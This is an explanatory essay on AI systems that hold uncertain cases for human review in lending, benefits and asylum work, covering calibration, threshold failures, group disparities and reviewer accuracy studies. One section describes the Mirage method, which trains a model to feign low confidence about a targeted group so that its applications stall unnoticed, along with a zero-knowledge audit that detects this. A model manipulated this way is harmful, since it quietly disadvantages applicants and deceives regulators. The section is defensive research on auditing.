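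*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2021) distinguishes two reasons to hold back an application. *Ambiguity rejection* applies when similar people have had different outcomes, and *novelty rejection* applies when the model had little or no data on similar people. A well-trained model's probabilities can be used to identify ambiguous cases, but its probability for a novel case is unreliable.

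A check of average calibration can easily miss this problem. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance of error for each of 10,000 applicants, but errs on about 4.8% of the 9,900 ordinary ones and 25% of the 100 rare ones. The overall error rate is 5.0%, as estimated. With a review cost of 0.1, Chow's rule would hold none of the rare applicants, although correct estimates would have led the office to hold all of them.

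An office that monitors the share of cases it holds back may not notice the problem either. Schmaltz also tested the language model Mixtral 8x7B, accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Nearly all answers were accepted in both tests, but the model was right on 93% of the accepted film reviews and only 68% of the accepted social media posts. Recalibrating its confidence on film reviews raised its accuracy on the accepted posts only to 71%.

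### Unusual applicants and wrong decisions

An office could ignore the chance of error and hold every application that a detector flags as unusual. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applications, 100 are unusual. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, so the office holds 80 + 495 = 575 applications. Only 14% of those held are unusual, because ordinary applications far outnumber unusual ones in the pool.

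Suppose the system also errs on 30% of unusual cases and 3% of ordinary ones:

| Applications | Number | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual, held | 80 | 24 |
| Unusual, not held | 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary, held | 495 | 15 |
| Ordinary, not held | 9,405 | 282 |

The held applications contain 39 of the 327 errors, or about 12%. The error rate among the system's own decisions falls only from 3.3% to 3.1%. A perfect detector would catch fewer errors, 30 (9%), because it would hold only the applications from the 100 unusual applicants.

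Detecting unusual people and detecting errors are therefore different aims. The detector still helps people like Halina. If reviewers corrected every mistake they saw, the share of unusual applicants with a wrong decision would fall from 30% to 6%. But an office that wants far fewer errors overall also needs a way to find the 282 errors among ordinary applicants. The share of all errors found in the held applications depends on the assumed rates. If the system erred on only 0.3% of ordinary cases, that share would be 43%.

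*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the same distinction for classifiers in general. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends testing any score used to detect errors on the classifier's actual errors.

### When a higher threshold helps

Holding back the least confident decisions should make the remaining ones more accurate. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states that accuracy never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if there are no *inversion zones*. An inversion zone is a range of confidence in which decisions are right more often than decisions made with higher confidence.

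Raising the confidence threshold can make a system less accurate on the applications it decides. Suppose decisions with a confidence of 0.8 to 0.9 are right 96% of the time, and an equal number with higher confidence are right 92% of the time. With a threshold of 0.8, the system is right in 94% of the cases it decides. Raising the threshold to 0.9 holds back the more accurate half, so accuracy falls to 92%. A ReLU network that is nearly certain about applicants far from its training data could cause this lower accuracy at the top of the confidence scale.

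The proof is short, because the accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy at the higher one and the accuracy in between. As Doku acknowledges, the theorem basically requires cases with higher confidence to be correct more often. A badly calibrated score can meet this requirement, because only the order of the cases matters. Chow's rule also needs the estimated chance of error to be accurate, because it compares that estimate with an actual cost.

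Doku more usefully distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. *Structural uncertainty* comes from missing data, for instance when a lender has few customers like Halina. *Contextual uncertainty* comes from circumstances the model doesn't observe, such as a change in policy or in people's behaviour. The number of similar past cases is a sensible measure of confidence when the uncertainty is structural, but it can be misleading when the uncertainty is contextual. A benefit office may have thousands of records on 58-year-olds from before the SNAP age limit changed, and all of them would support the wrong answer.

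Doku tested this on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. The figures are the typical error in the predicted rating, so lower is better:

| Test ratings | None held | 10% held | 25% held |
|---|---|---|---|
| From new users | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.012 |
| Of new films | 1.068 | 1.063 | 1.062 |
| From a later period | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |

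For the later period, holding back a quarter of the predictions left the rest less accurate than holding back none. Resetting the thresholds on recent data didn't help, because the ranking was wrong. Choosing by disagreement among five models worked much better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001 when Doku held back 25%. Choosing by how recent the ratings were also helped, though less.

Confidence also worked well in a test on 10,000 hospital stays, where a model had to assign each patient to a care pathway. Raising the confidence threshold increased the model's accuracy on the cases it decided from 35% to 93%, but at 93% it decided only 3% of all cases. Confidence can therefore rank cases well even when the model is too inaccurate to decide many of them.

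Doku recommends checking past cases for inversion zones before using a threshold. This takes little work, but a lender can check only the applicants it approved. Doku also notes that the evidence for failure under contextual uncertainty comes mainly from the one film dataset.

### Learning from past errors

An alternative is to train a second model to recognise "exceptions", the kinds of cases on which the first model made large errors, but these can change over time. Suppose a lender's largest errors last year were on applications from self-employed people. After interest rates rise, the largest errors may be on applications from people with large existing debts, but the second model will keep flagging the self-employed.

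Doku labelled the 5% of training ratings with the largest errors as exceptions and trained a simple classifier to recognise them. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.71 on the training ratings and 0.61 to 0.62 on the three test sets. The share of ratings with errors above the same cutoff rose from 5% in training to between 14% and 16% in the test sets. Doku's explanation is that the label doesn't separate large errors caused by a lasting weakness of the model from those caused by a temporary change in circumstances.

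Part of the decline may have nothing to do with the shift, because all three comparisons were between training data and shifted data, and models usually make larger errors on new data even without a shift. The classifier also had little to learn from, since it used only the predicted rating, its square and the number of past ratings. In another of Doku's tests, a model trained to predict large errors was better than the count of past ratings at choosing which later ratings to hold. Past errors can be a useful signal, but an office should expect that signal to fade and retrain the second model on recent errors.

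### Groups that benefit less, or lose

Even when holding cases improves the average accuracy, it can widen the gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets in which models tend to rely on a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet had treatment. This is how accuracy changed for the group that each model served worst as it held more cases:

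| Dataset | Task | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird in photos | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Rose and fell |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, holding back half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In CelebA, the worst-served group was usually blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos. For them, the more confident the model was, the more likely it was to be wrong.

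Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence if its decision is right and the negative of its confidence if the decision is wrong. A threshold of 1 holds back everyone with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with an average margin of 1, the model is right about 84% of people when it decides every application, and about 96% of those it still decides with the threshold. In a group with an average of −0.5, its accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the correct decisions than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below.

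The researchers also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of correct and wrong decisions but spread them across groups without favouring any. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-served group. The datasets contain photos, X-rays and text, and the researchers chose them for their known shortcuts, so the effect may be smaller for an ordinary loan model.

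The paper proposes fixing the model before adding a threshold. When the researchers trained models to minimise loss on the worst-served group, holding back cases improved accuracy both on average and for the worst-served group on all five datasets. This training requires a group label for each past case. A lender may have labels for age or sex, but nobody has one for people with Halina's combination of circumstances.

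Later research has not removed the problem. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced the error rate but did not make outcomes more balanced across demographic groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds penalise small subgroups, because models are uncertain about groups on which they have little data. It proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every fixed answer for a subgroup, and otherwise deciding cases in small subgroups in line with the larger ones they belong to. This would spare Halina a wait, but the system might judge her mostly by younger people's repayment records.

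### Who pays for the delay

A review makes the applicant wait, a burden that offices tend to overlook when they think of d as the cost of staff time. In the illustrative example, 80% of unusual applicants wait, against 5% of ordinary ones. The system would have decided 56 of the 80 held unusual cases correctly, so those people wait without getting a better decision.

An office that ignores the harm of making applicants wait can hold too many applications. The system is wrong about 6.8% of the 575 held applications. If staff time costs 0.05 per review and reviewers correct every mistake, reviewing all of them is worthwhile. If harm to the applicant from waiting adds another 0.1, d rises to 0.15 and reviewing the whole group is no longer worthwhile. Reviewing only the unusual applicants, about whom the system is wrong 30% of the time, would still be worthwhile, but the detector can't separate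 them from the 495 false alarms.

Delay can also create a legal problem. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses UK law for decisions that a person makes with the help of a model. If the office withholds uncertain predictions from the decision-maker, some applicants get an AI-assisted decision and others an unaided one. In lending, unaided decisions take longer and vary more between loan officers, and the applicants who get them are likely to include more people from under-represented groups.

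They consider this unlikely to be direct discrimination, because uncertainty isn't a close enough stand-in for a characteristic such as race or sex. It could still be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The office would then have to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That is harder if it could instead have recalibrated the model, set different thresholds for different groups, or shown the uncertain prediction with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds but are unsure how it would affect the quality of decisions.

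### Holding people back on purpose

An institution could also use abstention to get rid of applicants it doesn't want. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that labels a disfavoured group "uncertain" and sends its members through such a demanding review that many give up. The lender has refused hardly anyone, so a regulator who counts refusals sees nothing wrong.

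The researchers built a training method, Mirage, to show that this is possible. The model learns normally except on the targeted group, where training pushes it towards the correct answer but with very low confidence, such as 60% for the correct outcome and 40% for the other. A lender that holds back every application with confidence below 70% will then hold back nearly the whole group.

In a test on credit data, the manipulation targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the dataset. Accuracy barely changed, going from 91.7% to 91.8% overall and from 93.6% to 93.7% within the targeted group. Checking accuracy would therefore not reveal the manipulation, even though the model now appeared unsure about people it almost always got right.

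An auditor can detect the manipulation by checking calibration, which means sorting decisions into bands by confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. Suppose the band around 60% contains 300 decisions that are truly uncertain, of which 60% are right, and 100 targeted ones, of which 94% are right. The band's accuracy is then 68.5%, which is 8.5 percentage points above its confidence. In the credit test, the gap in the affected band was 11 points.

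A lender may refuse to show its model to an auditor, or may show a different one. The proposed check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it:

1. The lender commits to a model, which prevents it from swapping the model during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender proves that the confidence scores for these cases come from the committed model, and that the calibration gap in every band is below a public limit.

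The auditor learns only whether the model passed. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, or about 70 minutes for 10,000 cases. For a large image model, it took more than five minutes per case.

The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed such people from the reference data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. This could seriously limit the check in lending, because a lender that has stalled a group's applications for years will have few repayment records from that group. A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often badly calibrated by accident.

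A lender can also pass the check and still delay some groups' applications. If it never collects the information that would separate good from bad risks in a group, its model's predictions for that group will be uncertain but well calibrated. It could also have reviewers take some groups' applications last. To detect such delays, a regulator would have to compare how often each group's applications are put on hold and for how long.

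## How well human reviewers catch the errors

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is right more often than the system. The calculations about holding back applications mostly assumed that reviewers correct every mistake they see. Experiments with benefit workers suggest that this assumption is far too optimistic, at least when the reviewer also sees the system's answer.

### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

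Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, but don't decide the applications. They averaged about four years of experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

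The questions came from a set of 770, based on the mistakes that official quality checks find in real SNAP cases. They were deliberately hard, and the caseworkers said only about half resembled their daily work. Two quality-control experts confirmed each answer.

A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 participants also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, including wrong ones, to set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100%.

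| Accuracy of the chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, but caseworkers who copied every suggestion would have scored at least 96%. Once the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, further improvements to it helped caseworkers much less. On hard questions, caseworkers got 22% right on their own and only 65% right when the chatbot always showed them the correct answer.

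To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one:

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer on their own. Accuracy on these fell from 75% to 30%, a drop of 60%, though the researchers describe it as about two thirds. The figure is rough because it comes from only four questions. It is probably also a little too high, because the researchers sorted questions into easy and hard by how well the control group had done on them, and some will have counted as easy only because that group happened to guess well.

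The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not change significantly with its quality. More experienced caseworkers did hardly any better.

About 37% of participants failed a check that they were reading the instructions closely. Excluding them didn't change the direction of the results. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in because real caseworkers also get distracted, which seems reasonable.

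### When a review adds errors

In the earlier example of 10,000 applications, the office held 80 applications from unusual people for review, and the system would have decided 24 of them wrongly. Suppose the reviewers see the system's answers and do as well as the caseworkers did on the 35 questions. They correct 19% of the 24 wrong answers, but they also replace 27% of the 56 right ones with wrong ones. The review delays all 80 decisions and leaves about 35 of them wrong instead of 24.

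The figures for easy questions give 25 wrong decisions, so the review achieves nothing. Reviewers who didn't see the system's answers would leave 20 wrong decisions if they got 75% right on their own, but 50 if they got only 38% right. Hiding the system's answers therefore helps if the reviewers know the rules well and does a lot of harm if they don't.

The caseworkers answered from memory, typically in under 40 seconds, whereas a loan officer would have Halina's file and the lender's policy, so this result doesn't predict how well reviewers in any real office would do. Still, an office should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the kinds of cases it plans to send them, with and without the system's answer.

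An office could also ask reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the system's answer. A disagreement would then be a reason to look again. Gosciak and colleagues didn't test this; their caseworkers saw the question and the suggestion together.

### Questions that depend on the client's circumstances

Each question came with a short description of a client, including age and disability status. For most questions, these details didn't affect the answer, but for four of the 45, the answer depended on a combination of them. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from their income. Seniors and disabled people can, but other adults can't. One client, Halina, was 58 and not disabled, so she couldn't deduct the cost yet but would be able to in two years.

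Caseworkers did worse on these questions than on the others, whether or not they saw a chatbot's suggestion. Changing the client's age or sex had no significant effect on accuracy when it was irrelevant to the answer, so the difficulty seems to have been working out how a rule applied to a particular person, not older clients as such. But with only four questions, these rules may just have happened to be obscure.

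Vals AI reported that language models also have trouble with questions that combine several rules on its Public Benefits Bench, so reviewers and models may fail on the same cases. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier research in which showing people a model's confidence did not improve their accuracy when they and the model made similar mistakes. They also cite evidence that people working with AI tend to do worse than the better of the two working alone.

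The experiment did not compare ordinary cases with out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. All the questions were about existing SNAP rules, so the results provide little evidence of how caseworkers would handle a situation the rules don't cover.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule usually assumes the same review cost, d, for every applicant. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that also take into account how likely the reviewer is to be wrong about each case. If e is the system's chance of error for an applicant, h the reviewer's, and c the cost of the staff time and the wait, with a wrong decision costing 1, the office should pass the case to the reviewer when

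e > h + c

Suppose c is 0.05, the system has a 30% chance of being wrong about Halina, and the loan officer has a 10% chance. The right-hand side is then 0.15, so the lender should hold her application. For another applicant, whose result depends on a long chain of exceptions, the system's chance of error might also be 30% but the loan officer's 40%. Chow's rule with an average d would send both cases to the loan officer, while learning to defer would send only Halina's. The other case should probably go to a specialist who knows the policy, since a 30% chance of error is too high to accept.

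To train such a system, developers need past cases with both the correct result and the reviewer's decision. From these, the model can learn when to answer and when to choose an additional option, "pass to a person". During training, choosing this option counts as a mistake if the reviewer got the case wrong.

A lender with only a handful of past customers like Halina can't estimate h for her any more reliably than e. The estimates also go out of date when reviewers leave or gain experience. Learning to defer is therefore most useful for common kinds of difficult case, such as a type of income that staff regularly misjudge.

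### A trial in a benefit office

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with adjudicators who decide real claims at Colorado's unemployment insurance office. When someone has quit a job, an adjudicator has to find out why, which often means sending more questions to the worker or the employer. The researchers built a tool that suggested topics to ask about and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

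The tool used small versions of Llama 3, which the researchers trained on past claims. Data about claimants could not leave the office's secure system, so the researchers had to use models that could run inside it. A current model might write better questions.

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, using the tool in alternate weeks. The researchers gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Six members of the office's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

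The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance. It seemed to speed up some claims that were already quick. On complicated claims, adjudicators spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it. The reviewers showed no clear preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool. Yet all eight adjudicators called it useful, and half thought it saved them time.

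Reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the office had originally sent in 54% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31%, though with only 90 comparisons this difference could be chance. They also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Most or all of the apparent improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI, which the office could have missed without this control group.

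Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average, since managers helped choose them. They had no backlog to clear and saw the information laid out clearly in one place. They also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. If the second explanation is right, giving reviewers more time and a clearer display could improve their work as much as giving them an AI tool.

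The adjudicators used the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time, and the quality team strongly preferred the edited versions. This looks much better than the results from Los Angeles, but the tasks were very different. The adjudicators' task had no single correct list of questions, and the researchers did not plant mistakes in the drafts to see whether anyone noticed. The trial also didn't measure whether better questions led to better decisions.

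The tool may have helped some adjudicators more than others. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality team clearly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Without the tool, their questionnaires had been worse than their colleagues'. Two people aren't enough to be sure, but a list of suggested questions could plausibly help a reviewer who has never seen a case like Halina's.

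### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office relies on human review for the tool that summarises asylum interviews. In the 2024 pilot, specialists removed the faulty 9% of summaries before caseworkers could use them, so the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but only with those summaries already removed.

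The tool went into general use in April 2026 without a specialist checking every summary. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. In a second stage, they looked at 56 summaries again, and 30 failed, or 15% of the whole sample.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* concludes from this that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. Its figures come from ministers' answers and freedom of information requests.

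The comparison with the pilot is less reliable than it looks, because the two checks may have used different standards. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes a Home Office reply on how the live check works. A summary fails if it is not useful for getting an overview of the case or if it scores 2 or less for consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out important facts, but a low score on this does not make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was one of two reasons for removing a summary. The new standard could therefore be stricter about usefulness and more lenient about omissions. Illingworth also reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries unaccounted for.

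Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That share is an estimate based on about 70,000 cases in the four months, because the Home Office has not published the number of summaries. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries they checked at random, the 22% failure rate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000, so the small share matters less than it seems to. But if one claim in a hundred is of some unusual kind, a sample of 203 will contain about two of them, too few to show how often summaries of such claims fail.

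None of these figures are broken down by type of case, so they do not show whether the tool summarises unusual claims as well as ordinary ones.

The Home Office responds that caseworkers must still read all the evidence and decide the claim themselves. In a reply recorded by Parallel Parliament on 28 April 2026, the minister Alex Norris added that regular quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document. He also said that caseworkers can report errors in the policy search tool to a dedicated inbox, and that the Home Office was setting one up for summaries. This reply came before the sampling results. Illingworth reports that the inbox received seven reports in four months, a count that probably reflects how often people report problems more than how often problems occur.

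An error in a summary should do less harm if caseworkers also read the whole transcript. But the main benefit the Home Office claims for the tool is that caseworkers got through interview transcripts 23 minutes faster. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That goes a bit too far, since people can read a long document faster once they know what it is about, and some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. The argument is still a good reason to check how much of the transcript caseworkers read.

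Caseworkers were already struggling before the tool went into general use. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) covers the second half of 2025. The Home Office wanted at least 75% of decisions to get one of the two best quality scores, but inspectors calculated that only 54% did in the year to October 2025, and the Home Office's own figure was 62%. About 84% of caseworkers who answered a survey thought senior managers put quantity before quality.

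This kind of pressure probably harms unusual claims most. More than 80% of the surveyed caseworkers said they didn't have enough time for interviews, and case complexity was the only cause of suspended interviews identified in the monthly data. Caseworkers were also leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, so few stayed long enough to see many rare cases.

Adding another layer of human review does not help much if that layer is also unreliable. When senior caseworkers reviewed specialists' checks of asylum decisions, they found only 38% of the checks satisfactory.

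### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the original file because summaries and forms can omit what makes a case unusual. If a summary leaves out Halina's credit record in another country, a loan officer who reads only the summary won't know to look for it. Linking each statement in a summary to its source would make checking faster. The asylum summaries in the pilot had no such links, which the Home Office said was to keep the tool simple.

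The reviewer should also know why the system held the case. A loan officer who reads "two years of records at age 58" can ask where Halina's earlier records are, whereas "OOD score: 45" is no use to them. General warnings that the AI may be wrong are less promising. Gosciak and colleagues point out that there is little evidence that such warnings work, and that they could also make people distrust correct answers. The researchers suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word so that caseworkers can check it, but they haven't yet shown that this improves accuracy.

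Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to overrule the system. Under the EU's AI Act, many systems used for credit, public benefits, asylum and hiring count as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply to the uses listed above from 2 December 2027.

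Formal authority to overrule the system is of little use if a reviewer has a daily target and overruling takes an extra hour of paperwork. An office can check for this by comparing how often reviewers overrule the system on busy and quiet days. If they do it much less when the queue is long, they are probably approving answers they haven't had time to check.

An office has to review some cases that the system did not flag, or it will never find out what the detector misses. In the example with 10,000 applications, 9,425 were not held, and 288 of those had wrong decisions. A random sample of 300 would contain about nine errors, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but probably no more than one unusual applicant. The office should therefore sample extra cases from just below the detector's cutoff and give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate.

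The people who check this sample should not see the system's answers. If they did, and were as easily misled as the caseworkers in Los Angeles, they would catch only about two of the nine errors, and the office would conclude that its system was far more accurate than it is.
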